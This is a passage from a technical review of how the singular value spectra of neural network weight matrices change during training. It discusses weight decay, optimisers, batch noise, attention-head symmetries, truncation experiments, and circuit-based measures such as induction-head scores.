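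Yunis and colleagues offer an intuition for this, which they call speculative. The penalty on a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, and the largest ones do most to reduce the loss, so a network can lower the penalty cheaply by giving up the small ones. One can make the argument exact in a linear network with two matrices. With weight decay of strength λ, the equations for a mode of strength c in the data become

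τ da/dt = b(c − ab) − λa,  τ db/dt = a(c − ab) − λb.

If a and b are equal, growth stops when ab = c − λ. Every mode therefore ends up weaker by λ, and modes weaker than λ disappear. The table shows the result for modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5.

| Weight decay λ | Final strengths | Effective rank of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0.5 | 2.34 |
| 0.4 | 2.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.1, 0.1, 0 | 1.20 |
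| 3.5 | 0, 0, 0 | Undefined |

In the last row, the whole network collapses, which follows from the same rule as the fall in rank. The bias towards few directions comes from multiplying matrices together. With only one matrix, each mode would settle at c/(1 + λ), so all of them would shrink by the same proportion and the effective rank would stay at 2.34.

With more layers, weight decay increasingly favours a few strong modes over many weak ones. The smallest total penalty for carrying a mode of strength z through L matrices is L z^(2/L). With one matrix, a single mode of strength 4 has a penalty of 16, while four modes of strength 1 have a combined penalty of 4. With four matrices, the penalty is 8 for the single mode and 16 for the four weaker ones. Yunis and colleagues cite a related argument by Timor, Vardi and Shamir that signals fade as they pass through the layers if every singular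 value is below one. Twelve layers that each halve a signal leave about 0.02 per cent of it, so a deep network has to keep at least a few singular values large.

### Raising weight decay until the network collapses

Yunis and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by training the UNet, the LSTM and the transformer with coefficients of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, and VGG with 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Larger coefficients lowered effective rank more, and at the high end the weights collapsed towards zero. The coefficient at which this happened depended on the network and the task.

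VGG collapsed at a smaller weight decay coefficient than the other three models. Yunis and colleagues suspect the optimiser, because VGG used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and the others used AdamW. Each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the coefficient times the learning rate, and stochastic gradient descent usually runs at a much higher learning rate than AdamW. At a learning rate of 0.001, a coefficient of 10 removes 1 per cent of every weight per step, so a singular value that the gradient no longer maintains halves in about 70 steps. Coefficients are therefore hard to compare between papers without the learning rates. Effective rank is uninformative once a matrix has collapsed, because it ignores scale and reflects only the relative sizes of the tiny singular values that remain.

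In the thesis, Yunis reports that moderate weight decay can improve performance, and that networks trained with heavy weight decay still generalise at much lower rank until the rank becomes too low for the task. He suggests that a language model may need more directions than a ten-class image classifier because it has to memorise rare words. The sweep shows that weight decay lowers rank in practical networks, but it does not establish that lower rank improves generalisation, because weight decay also changes the relative size of each training step.

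Only the transformer with the highest decay developed tight alignment between the top directions of successive layers. The linear equations may explain why. In them, a² − b² never changes without decay, so any initial imbalance between layers persists. Decay shrinks that imbalance exponentially, at a rate of 2λ/τ. The equations don't explain why the other three networks failed to align.

### True and random labels

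Weight decay cannot account for every difference in rank. Yunis and colleagues trained an MLP on CIFAR-10 without it, once with the true labels and once with random labels, following an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and others. The original experiment reduced the learning rate to zero during training, but Yunis and colleagues kept it constant because networks with random labels converge late and would otherwise have done much of their learning at a lower rate than networks with true labels.

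A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels both reached zero training error. The inner layers had low effective rank with true labels and much higher effective rank with random ones. Alignment between the middle layers persisted with true labels, but with random labels it appeared and then vanished.

Both runs used the same images and ten output classes, so the difference must come from how the labels relate to the images. Yunis and colleagues attribute it to structure that images in a class share. A direction that helps to separate ships from frogs is useful for thousands of photographs. With random labels, no such direction exists, and the network has to tell individual photographs apart. A purely linear map from the 3,072 pixel values could not fit random labels for all 50,000 training images, so the hidden layers have to keep many images distinct.

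This comparison is better than most of those available for grokking because one network generalises, the other can only memorise, and neither has weight decay. Its main weakness is that final rank alone does not show how the two networks diverged. Without decay, the random starting weights remain, so the memorising network may have gained many strong directions or just failed to gain a few dominant ones. The latter happened in Mehendale and Chopra's small network trained on shuffled answers, whose effective rank barely changed.

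The comparison also used an MLP, not a transformer. In the thesis, Yunis extends it to VGG and the LSTM and finds similar but weaker results, though the LSTM never completely fitted its random labels. A matching test for language models would train one transformer on ordinary text and another on the same tokens shuffled, using a corpus small enough for both to memorise.

### Muon: higher rank and faster learning

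Lower rank does not always accompany better learning. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models with 160 million parameters on web text, using either Muon, which kept rank high, or Adam, both without weight decay. After 10,000 steps, validation loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam.

The comparison of Muon with Adam computes effective rank from squared singular values, as Truong does. A random 768 by 768 matrix has an effective rank of about 466, so training can raise or lower it. Effective rank rose under Muon. Across ten random seeds, the value, attention output and MLP matrices had more even singular values under Muon than under Adam from the start of training. Muon's results also varied little between seeds, while Adam's fluctuated during training and depended heavily on the starting weights. Models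 with 700 million parameters showed the same difference in rank.

Wang and colleagues explain the advantage by treating these matrices as associative memories. Suppose the vector s represents the question of where the United Nations is headquartered, and the vector o represents New York. Adding the matrix osᵀ to the weights stores the fact, because multiplying the updated weights by s returns o. Many facts can share one matrix without interfering if their question vectors are at right angles. The gradient is a sum of similar terms, and its singular values are larger for facts that occur more often in the training text. Muon sets all these singular values to one, so it strengthens rare and common facts at nearly the same rate.

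The choice of optimiser can greatly affect how well a model learns rare facts. Suppose the one-layer model that Wang and colleagues analyse is trained on 1,000 facts, and 200 of them make up 80 per cent of the training data. Each common fact then occurs 16 times as often as each rare one. A single step of plain gradient descent large enough to bring the common facts to 99 per cent probability leaves the rare ones at about 0.2 per cent. A Muon step brings both groups to roughly 99 per cent. Adam can behave either way, depending on how the vectors for the facts overlap. The analysis assumes that all the vectors are at right angles, which Wang and colleagues found to be approximately true in Llama 3.

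A more realistic test used models trained to answer questions about invented people, such as where someone was born or studied. The most common person had 196,608 training examples, and 16,384 people had six each. The table gives the percentage of answers whose first token was correct after 10,000 steps.

| Training examples per person | Muon | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
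| 96 | 100 | 100 | 42 |
| 24 | 100 | 89 | 29 |
| 6 | 98 | 26 | 13 |

Muon may lead partly because it learns faster. On people with 24 examples, Adam rose from 30 per cent at step 5,000 to 89 per cent at step 10,000, and with more training it might also have caught up on the rarest group. The task measures recall of facts from the training set, not generalisation to new ones. Unrelated facts share little structure, so high rank suits this task for much the same reason that it suits random labels.

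Wang and colleagues also applied Muon to only some of the matrices. Using it for the value, output and MLP matrices gave a validation loss of 3.59, close to the full Muon result. Using it for only the query and key matrices gave 3.89, hardly better than Adam, even though Muon makes their spectra more even too. The same kind of spectral change therefore accompanies a large benefit in one group of matrices and almost none in the other, which is a strong reason not to judge learning by effective rank averaged over a whole model.

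### Noise from the choice of training examples

Singular values also move because each training step uses a random batch of examples. The gradient from a batch of size B equals the true gradient plus noise proportional to 1/√B, and the learning rate α multiplies both. *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2024) works out how this noise affects the spectrum, building on Freeman Dyson's 1962 description of how the eigenvalues of a randomly changing matrix move.

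Let xᵢ be the i-th squared singular value. In one step of stochastic gradient descent, it changes by

αKᵢ + (α²/B) Σ gᵢ²/(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (α/√B) √2 gᵢηᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other squared singular values xⱼ. Kᵢ is the pull from the loss, gᵢ measures the strength of the gradient noise, and ηᵢ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance one. The middle term pushes neighbouring values apart, and the push grows as they come closer.

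A small example shows where this repulsion comes from. The symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two equal eigenvalues. If noise changes both off-diagonal zeros to 0.02, or both to −0.02, the eigenvalues become 0.98 and 1.02. Noise of this kind always separates equal eigenvalues.

Over many steps, the pull of the loss balances the noise from sampling batches. The pull is proportional to the learning rate α, and the variance of the noise is proportional to α²/B, where B is the batch size. The random spread of a singular value around a stable value is therefore proportional to √(α/B). Quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate halves this spread, and doubling both leaves it unchanged.

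Aarts and colleagues confirmed this in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer generative network for which they could calculate the target spectrum exactly. The average distance between neighbouring eigenvalues grew with √(α/B), and the learned spectrum approached the target only as α/B approached zero. Two directions that matter equally in the data can therefore end up with different singular values. This is a reason for caution in studies such as Xu's, which use the gap between the two largest singular values as a signal of grokking.

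For transformers, the evidence is only descriptive. Aarts and colleagues trained a very small GPT, with 210,000 parameters, using AdamW. They did not test the scaling with learning rate and batch size in this model, where AdamW's adaptive steps complicate that dependence. The spectra of the model's key matrices initially followed the Marchenko-Pastur law. By step 5,000, between 15 and 25 per cent of the distribution had moved into a tail beyond it, which is about two to four of the 16 singular values in each matrix.

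The part that still looked random also changed. In a first-layer key matrix, its fitted variance rose from 0.34 to 0.76, which raises the upper limit for random singular values by about half. Aarts and colleagues suggest that training may have randomised this part further. A growing singular value is therefore weak evidence of a learned direction unless it also separates from the rest of the spectrum.

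### Sudden changes at learning-rate drops

VGG's effective rank changed sharply at the fixed points in training where its learning rate fell tenfold. In 2024, Yunis and colleagues called the drop the likely cause of one such transition, and Yunis's thesis attributes the sharp transitions to the drops without qualification. Dyson's equation gives a plausible reason, since a tenfold cut at constant batch size should eventually narrow the random spread by a factor of about 3.2. Nobody has tested whether this explains the changes in VGG, and smaller steps also let the weights settle in ways unrelated to random spread.

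Whatever the mechanism, these transitions look like a new phase of learning. They are abrupt, they affect many matrices at once, and the loss often falls at the same time. The learning-rate cuts in GPT-2 Small also immediately changed how fast its spectra moved. A plot of singular values against training steps should therefore always include the learning rate.

### Controls for a claimed phase of learning

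The control that takes the least compute is to resume training from a checkpoint saved shortly before the spectral change, with one setting altered. If the change coincides with a drop in the learning rate, one branch should postpone the drop. If the change is then delayed too, it is due to the schedule. Other branches can halve the weight decay or enlarge the batch, with the size of the weights logged throughout. If the change comes from an unused direction shrinking, it should slow down under weaker decay, and the network should already have its new ability.

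Testing the role of the data requires a second run from the same initial weights, trained on shuffled labels or tokens until it reaches the same training loss as the first. Branches from a late checkpoint cannot test this, because the network has already learned from the original data. If the spectrum changes in the same way in both runs, the change reflects fitting data in general rather than discovering shared structure. A run with Muon would test whether the ability depends on falling rank, since the ability may appear while rank is rising.

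Changing the batch shape can also move the learning event itself. The formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues predicts that a model trained on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens starts to form induction heads at about step 780. With 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the predicted start is about step 650, although the number of tokens per batch and the learning-rate schedule are the same. Checkpoints every 25 steps could resolve that difference. If a spectral change marks the formation of induction heads, it should appear about 130 steps earlier in the second run. A direct test for the heads in both runs would confirm that they had also formed earlier.

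## What singular values leave out

Controls for the learning rate, weight decay and batch noise can show that a change in the singular values comes from learning, but not what the network learned. Most of the information in a matrix lies in its singular vectors. A 768 by 768 matrix takes 589,824 numbers to describe, and only 768 of them, about 0.13 per cent, are singular values.

### The same spectrum in a broken network

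A matrix Q that only rotates or reflects vectors satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Let Q and R be two such matrices, and let W = USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix. Then

QWR = (QU) S (RᵀV)ᵀ.

Let a weight matrix W have the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, and let Q and R be rotations or reflections. Then QWR = (QU)S(RᵀV)ᵀ. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and right angles, so the columns of QU and RᵀV are still valid singular vectors, and the right-hand side is a singular value decomposition of QWR with the same S. W and QWR therefore also have the same effective rank, stable rank and alpha.

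Reordering the rows of a matrix changes its output but not its singular values. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) sends the input (1, 1) to (4, 0). With its rows swapped, it sends the same input to (0, 4), but its singular values are still 2.83 and 1.41. In a language model, each row of the unembedding matrix produces the score of one token. Shuffling these rows gives each token's score to some other token, which makes the predictions useless but leaves the singular values of every matrix in the model unchanged.

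Some shuffles leave the network's behavior unchanged, such as reordering an MLP's hidden units in its input and output matrices together. Two networks with the same singular values may therefore behave identically or very differently.

The effect of a large singular value also depends on the direction of its singular vectors. In language models, a few tokens acquire vectors far larger than those of other tokens. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) traces these large vectors to the leading input singular vector of a matrix that approximates the relevant parts of the network. Rotating that singular vector would not change the singular value, but different tokens, or none, could then acquire unusually large vectors.

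A network can learn by rotating the singular vectors of its weight matrices while the singular values stay the same, and a plot of the spectrum would not show this change. Spectra can still follow learning in practice, because gradient descent does not rotate matrices at random.

### Different spectra in the same attention head

The opposite problem arises in attention, where the spectra can change while the function stays the same. The attention score between tokens with vectors x and y is, up to a constant,

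(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y,

so only the product of the query and key matrices matters. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q. The new product is

W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ M W_K = W_QᵀW_K,

and every score is unchanged.

Suppose the query and key matrices are both the 2 by 2 identity, and M multiplies the first coordinate by 10. For x = (1, 2) and y = (2, 1), the original score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. After the change, the query is (0.1, 2), the key is (20, 1), and the score is still 4.

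| Matrix | Singular values before | Singular values after | Effective rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1, 1 | 1, 0.1 | 1.36 |
| Key | 1, 1 | 10, 1 | 1.36 |
| Product | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

Training can produce changes of this kind. The squared weights of the two matrices sum to 4 before the change and 102 after it, so weight decay pushes the matrices towards the first version. If a head started from the second version, decay would slowly raise the effective rank of both matrices from 1.36 towards 2, even if the gradient kept their product almost constant. Each matrix's singular values would show a clear trend although the head had learned nothing new.

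One can also change a head's value and output matrices together without changing what the head computes. In an MLP, the nonlinear function between the two matrices rules out most such changes. With ReLU, one can still multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

Rotary position encoding, which LLaMA and many other models use, restricts the choice of M. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query q and a key k is then qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the tokens. If both matrices use all the dimensions of the head, M preserves the scores at every distance only if M⁻¹RM = R for every R. For a single pair of coordinates, the matrices that satisfy this have rows

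(a, −b) and (b, a),

which means that they rotate the pair and scale both coordinates equally. The M in the example stretches just one coordinate, so it fails. At a distance where R is a quarter turn, the original matrices give a score of 3 and the altered ones give 39.9.

A head with 64 dimensions has 32 pairs, each of which rotates at its own speed, so M must treat them separately. That leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Half of them only rotate pairs, which doesn't affect the spectra. The other half are scale factors, which can change the spectra without changing the scores. For example, multiplying one pair by 10 in the keys and dividing it by 10 in the queries changes both spectra but leaves every score the same. Some models, including Pythia, rotate only part of each head's dimensions, so M is unrestricted within the rest.

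### The spectrum of the product

The spectrum of W_QᵀW_K is safer to track than the separate spectra of W_Q and W_K because M cannot affect it. In a model without rotary encoding, a change in this spectrum means the attention scores have changed for at least some possible inputs. The spectrum also takes little compute to calculate. In GPT-2 Small, the product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but at most 64 of its singular values are nonzero, and their squares are the eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix W_QW_QᵀW_KW_Kᵀ.

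With rotary encoding, each distance between tokens has its own query-key product, W_QᵀRW_K, and these products can have different spectra. Layer normalisation also multiplies each input coordinate by a trainable scale factor. Doubling all these factors and halving W_Q and W_K leaves the scores unchanged but divides the product's singular values by four. Conjecture suspects that Pythia's MLP weights shrink in a similar way, because weight decay usually does not apply to the scale factors. Multiplying the factors into the weight matrices before computing the spectrum avoids this problem.

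Products of weight matrices also need a different random baseline from single matrices. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished online article, simulates products of random matrices with GPT-2's dimensions and finds that their singular values spread more widely than the Marchenko-Pastur law allows for a single matrix. In theory, for large matrices of this shape, the largest nonzero singular value of the product is about 2.3 times the smallest, compared with 1.8 times for either matrix alone. Someone who applied the single-matrix range to a product would therefore find outliers even in an untrained network.

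The article finds that in trained GPT-2, the singular values of most heads are spread about as evenly as those of a random product. The largest values are mainly in the earliest layers, and larger models concentrate their attention products in fewer directions. A head with a random-looking spectrum may still have learned specific directions, though the article takes such a spectrum as a sign that training has singled out none. For example, a head could link each of 64 directions in the current token's vector to the matching direction in an earlier token's vector, much as an induction head matches tokens. If all the links were equally strong, its spectrum would be even flatter than a random one. Using the product removes the ambiguity caused by M, but heads whose products differ only by rotations still have the same singular values, even if they do different things.

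### When singular vectors settle

Yunis and colleagues tracked the singular vectors in their image classifier, image generator, speech recogniser and language model. For the i-th singular value, they multiplied the absolute cosine between the current and final output vectors by the absolute cosine between the current and final input vectors. The product is 1 when both vectors have reached their final directions. In all four networks, the vectors with the largest singular values settled earlier than those with smaller ones.

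Part of this difference comes from the spacing of the singular values. If a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix has entries 10 and 5, changing both zeros to 0.01 turns its leading singular vectors by about 0.1 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1.01 and 1, the same change turns them by 32 degrees. The largest singular values of a trained matrix are usually far apart, while the smaller ones are close together, so updates of equal size turn the lower vectors much more. Like the alignment score for neighbouring layers, the measure compares only vectors of equal rank, so it counts two vectors that swap ranks as having changed. Comparing the whole space spanned by, say, the bottom 100 vectors would show whether these directions are really still changing.

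A network's final top singular vectors depend on the individual training run. Yunis and colleagues copied a network partway through training and trained the copies separately. If the split came late enough, the two final networks shared their top singular vectors, and blends of their weights performed well. After an earlier split, they shared far less and the blends performed badly. Two networks with different early histories agreed little on their top singular vectors, even when they received the same data in the same order after the split. The architecture and data therefore do not determine these vectors, although they may still produce similar singular values. Large enough random disturbances to the weights removed the agreement and made the blends perform badly.

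Researchers at Conjecture studied when the singular directions in Pythia become interpretable. They took the top 30 singular vectors of a weight matrix, or of an attention head's value-output product, and listed the 20 tokens that each vector favoured most. They then counted exact matches with the lists from the end of training. The matches appeared very late and increased roughly exponentially towards the end, whereas the MLP spectra had taken shape by step 1,000. Larger models had more matches earlier. When the researchers read the lists, they found no clear meaning for much of training. Interpretable directions eventually formed, but their meanings continued to drift.

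Counting exact matches among top tokens makes the directions seem to settle later than they do. If token scores are roughly normally distributed over a vocabulary of 50,000, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its final position would share only about eight of its top 20 tokens with the final list. Similarity to the last checkpoint must also rise as training approaches that checkpoint, especially when the learning rate is falling. The manual inspection avoids these problems, but it depends on the readers' judgement. Conjecture also acknowledges that singular vectors may be a poor way to track what a model represents.

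The two studies are compatible, since a vector can settle earlier than others in its matrix and still turn enough to change its token list. Together they show that a stable spectrum does not reliably indicate when the directions stop changing.

### Removing small singular values

If a matrix's small singular values were mostly noise, one could set them to zero with little effect. *SMoA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, analyses this operation using the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem. The error in the matrix, measured as the sum of the squared differences between old and new entries, equals the sum of the squares of the removed singular values. In a large random square matrix, the bottom half of the singular values accounts for only 11 per cent of the total sum of squares, but even a small error in the matrix can cause a large error in the network's output.

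Yunis and colleagues tested this throughout training by removing half the singular values from every matrix except the final layer, without retraining. Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from one type of matrix across all blocks of the 410-million-parameter Pythia and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They also tested the language model BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

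| Network | Singular values removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues' four networks | Bottom half, nearly all matrices | Loss stays close to the full network's |
| Yunis and colleagues' four networks | Top half, nearly all matrices | Loss much further from the full network's |
| Pythia | Largest tenth, any one type | Large rise in perplexity |
| Pythia | Smallest tenth, MLP input or output | Larger rise than for a middle tenth |
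| BERT | Smallest tenth, before fine-tuning | Final accuracy within the spread of five runs |
| BERT | Smallest tenth, after fine-tuning | Accuracy falls sharply |

In Pythia's query, key and value matrices, the smaller a singular value was, the less it mattered. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. The MLP matrices, whose smallest singular values are outliers aligned with the activations, did not follow this order. Staats and colleagues found the same pattern for both the largest and smallest singular values of an MLP input matrix in BERT, with overlaps above 0.5. In Llama-8B, the gate and up-projection matrices showed it for the smallest singular values, but the down-projection matrix did not.

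The shape of the matrix matters because only a square matrix starts with singular values near zero. Pythia's MLP matrices have four times as many hidden units as inputs. Before training, the smallest tenth of the singular values in one of these matrices accounts for about 3.3 per cent of the sum of squares, compared with only 0.08 per cent in a square matrix.

A singular value's effect on the output also depends on the input. Removing the i-th singular value changes the output for an input x by a vector of length σᵢ|vᵢ·x|, where vᵢ is the corresponding right singular vector. Removing a singular value of 0.5 when the input component is 20 changes the output by 10, compared with 3 for a singular value of 3 and a component of 1. A small singular value may therefore serve to scale down a very large input component. Conjecture found extreme outliers in Pythia's activations, so such inputs are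 plausible.

Removing a direction can lower a network's accuracy even if the direction was never learned, because later layers can depend on random directions that training left unchanged. Staats and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The normal network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed singular values making up 80 per cent of the total in those two layers. The normal network still scored about 50 per cent, while the frozen one fell to chance. The claim that Pythia's directions were learned therefore also needs the evidence from their overlap with activations.

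The BERT result is harder to interpret. Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, and the final version of their paper reports that the smallest tenth can rank third in influence afterwards. But when the values are removed before fine-tuning, training can make them grow again and repair the damage, which can't happen when they are removed afterwards. Fine-tuning both networks again for the same number of steps after the removal would make the comparison fairer.

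In these studies, the largest singular values matter most. The findings conflict on whether importance always declines down the spectrum, which Yunis and colleagues could not test because they compared only two halves. The findings also conflict somewhat on how much removing small singular values harms the model, since the bottom half includes the smallest tenth, which matters in Pythia. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Yunis and colleagues judged closeness from loss curves for entire runs, where a gap of 0.1 looks small but raises perplexity by 10.5 per cent. They trained their language model on Wikitext-103, about 100 million words, whereas Pythia's small singular values became aligned only late in a run of 300 billion tokens. They also list a hidden dimension of 768, equal to the model's width. If this refers to the MLP, its matrices were square, and Staats and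 colleagues would not expect their smallest singular values to matter. Removing the bottom half and each tenth from the same Pythia checkpoint would settle most of the disagreement.

### Starting from a trained model's spectrum

If the spectrum contained much of what a model learns, a new model that started with a trained model's spectrum should have an advantage. In July 2026, *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* tested this with starting weights that have random singular vectors but imitate the trends in size and effective rank across the layers of 11 trained GPT-2-style models.

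One version copies only the relative sizes of the matrices. Another also makes the spectra less even by multiplying the i-th of n singular values by

exp(−5(1 − z)i/n),

where z is the relative depth of the block, and then restores the intended matrix size. A third version adjusts the overall scale to match trained models more closely. For comparison, the paper also started a model from the weights of a Chinese GPT-2, with new token embeddings. All the models had 24 layers and a width of 1,024, and trained for 90,000 steps on about 6 billion tokens. BLiMP, in the last column, tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

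| Starting weights | Validation perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity | BLiMP accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random | 21.68 | 51.9 | 80.0 |
| Imitated sizes | 22.06 | 51.3 | 76.2 |
| Imitated sizes and spectra | 22.24 | 53.8 | 80.6 |
| Imitated sizes and spectra, realistic scale | 21.93 | 52.1 | 80.0 |
| Chinese GPT-2 | 21.68 | 49.4 | 80.9 |

None of the imitations improved validation perplexity. The worst had a loss only 0.026 higher than the standard model, and each model was trained with a single random seed, so their ranking is unreliable. The starting spectra left traces in the final weights, so models with somewhat different spectra reached similar performance. This is further evidence that good performance does not require one particular spectrum.

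The paper concludes that trained weights may contain useful structure that coarse spectral summaries do not capture. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the Chinese model's weights, which included trained singular vectors, did no better than random weights on validation perplexity. They helped on WikiText-103 but hurt on one of the question-answering tests. Since a full set of trained weights gave so little advantage after 90,000 steps, the lack of an advantage from a spectrum is little evidence of how much structure the spectrum carries.

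The formula may also have matched the trained models' spectra poorly. Those spectra narrow towards the last layers, but if z runs from 0 at the first block to 1 at the last, the formula narrows the first block's spectrum most and leaves the last block's unchanged.

In the forum discussion of Conjecture's study, a commenter had proposed a related test in which a model starts with weights drawn from the distribution of trained weights. Faster training would show that the distribution mattered, while unchanged speed would suggest that it was a side effect of learning. A Conjecture researcher expected a small early gain that would fade. The final perplexities are consistent with a side effect, but they can't rule out a brief early gain.

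A more direct test would alter two copies of a trained model. In one, it would keep each weight matrix's singular values and replace the singular vectors with random ones. In the other, it would keep the singular vectors and replace the singular values with those of a random matrix. The number of training steps each copy needs to return to a given loss would show how much of the learned structure is in the singular values and how much is in the singular vectors.

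## Measures of circuits, activations and the loss landscape

Singular values do not include the directions in which a matrix acts, so they cannot identify the structure that formed. Researchers also track when structure emerges by testing for a particular circuit, measuring the shape of the loss around the current weights, and computing the spectra of activations and recent weight updates. Circuit tests show the timing most clearly, but researchers have to know the circuit beforehand. The other measures don't require that knowledge, but interpreting them takes further evidence.

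### Testing heads for induction

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests directly whether an attention head performs induction. The researchers draw 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and record where each head attends. When a token comes up again, an induction head should attend to the token that followed it last time. The prefix-matching score is the average attention on these targets over ten such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would give each target between 1 and 4 per cent. Because the tokens are random, memorised phrases cannot raise the score.

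In models with at least two layers, the scores rose abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the larger models and 1 to 3 billion in the small ones. Pythia's induction heads appear at about 2 billion tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, a difference that grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

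They then let each key include information about the previous token, so that a single layer could perform induction. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never improve in this way, did so, and two-layer models improved earlier. In another experiment, they removed heads from small models without MLPs and found that almost all of the improvement depended on the induction heads. These interventions are far stronger evidence of a causal link than two measures changing at the same time.

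The learning-rate warm-up in the small models ended at 1.5 billion tokens, within the period when the heads formed. The warm-up is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the altered models had the same schedule and changed at a different time. The dates for the larger models are rough because each had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, mostly at step numbers that doubled each time. Every result comes from a single run per model.

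The prefix-matching score takes little computation, but removing heads one at a time takes a lot. Olsson and colleagues evaluated 10,000 examples for every head at every checkpoint, and they estimate that the total computation grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. At that rate, a model with 13 billion parameters would need about 10,000 times as much computation as one with 13 million. They did not run the head-removal test on their larger models.

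### The trace of query-key eigenvalues

Olsson and colleagues also have a test that works mostly from the weights. Let the columns of E be the token embeddings, and let P be the value-output product of an earlier head that attends to the previous token. For a later head with query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, the matrix

T = Eᵀ W_QᵀW_K P E

has one row and one column per token. The entry in row s and column t is the contribution to the attention score when the current token is s and the token just before the attended position is t. For an induction head, these two tokens should match, so the diagonal entries should be large. Their sum is the trace, which also equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

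To compute the measure, Olsson and colleagues first record how strongly each earlier head attends to the previous token in a sample text. They then calculate T for each of those heads, sum the results weighted by these strengths, and take the trace of the sum. The measure is defined only from the second layer on.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, T could have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match each token with itself, or rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which match each token with the other one. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 1, but the trace is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The trace can therefore distinguish correct matches from incorrect ones when the singular values are the same.

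The small models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so T has more than four billion entries. Its trace equals the trace of the 768-by-768 matrix W_QᵀW_K P E Eᵀ, so it can be found without calculating every entry of T.

In the small models, the trace agreed well with the prefix-matching score. But it detects only one mechanism, so it would miss induction heads that work through token positions instead. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of some such heads in GPT-2. The training recipe also affects the trace, as it does weight spectra. When weight decay dropped at about 5 billion tokens, the trace curves bent visibly, although the heads had already formed.

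### Fourier synchronisation

For modular arithmetic, researchers can look for the frequencies that the known algorithm uses. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, averages each MLP unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then finds the frequency that best describes how this average varies between answers. The measure is the share of units with the most common frequency, rescaled so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all units have the same frequency.

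In nine runs on modular addition, the measure reached 0.8 between 500 and 3,000 steps before grokking (1,722 on average). The checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the shortest lead was a single checkpoint. Sivasankar described synchronisation as a cause of grokking, because raising the weight decay after synchronisation made the networks grok sooner.

A revised version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, withdraws the causal claim because the experiment had changed weight decay, not synchronisation. It also drops the addition runs without rechecking them. Its new experiments cover multiplication and six other group operations, with 20 seeds per task. All 179 networks that grokked had memorised their training data first, and in every task the average gap between memorisation and grokking was longer than the gap between synchronisation and grokking. As Sivasankar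 points out, any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will change before grokking.

Synchronisation was also a poor predictor of grokking. Within a task, networks that synchronised early were only slightly more likely to grok early (a rank correlation of 0.18). In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronisation and grokking varied more between seeds than the grokking step itself did, so adding a typical gap to the synchronisation step would predict grokking no better than guessing the average grokking step. Mehendale and Chopra found that a related measure, how closely each unit follows a single frequency, rises before grokking but also rises in every network that never groks.

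The measure takes little computation on these tasks, since addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 possible inputs. However, it requires knowing how to order the answers. Multiplication modulo 7 becomes addition if each number is written as a power of 3. The powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Ordering the answers by exponent revealed synchronisation earlier than the ordinary order did in 59 of 60 multiplication networks. In the ordinary order, synchronisation often appeared only after grokking, or not at all.

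Untrained networks score differently in the two orders. For multiplication modulo 97, 5 per cent of them score above 0.24 in the exponent order, while in the ordinary order 5 per cent score above 0.05. A shared threshold is therefore easier to reach in the exponent order, but Sivasankar found that the exponent-order score still reached its threshold first when both thresholds were set the same distance above their untrained levels.

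### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, requires no knowledge of the circuit. It measures how degenerate the loss landscape is, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε goes to zero.

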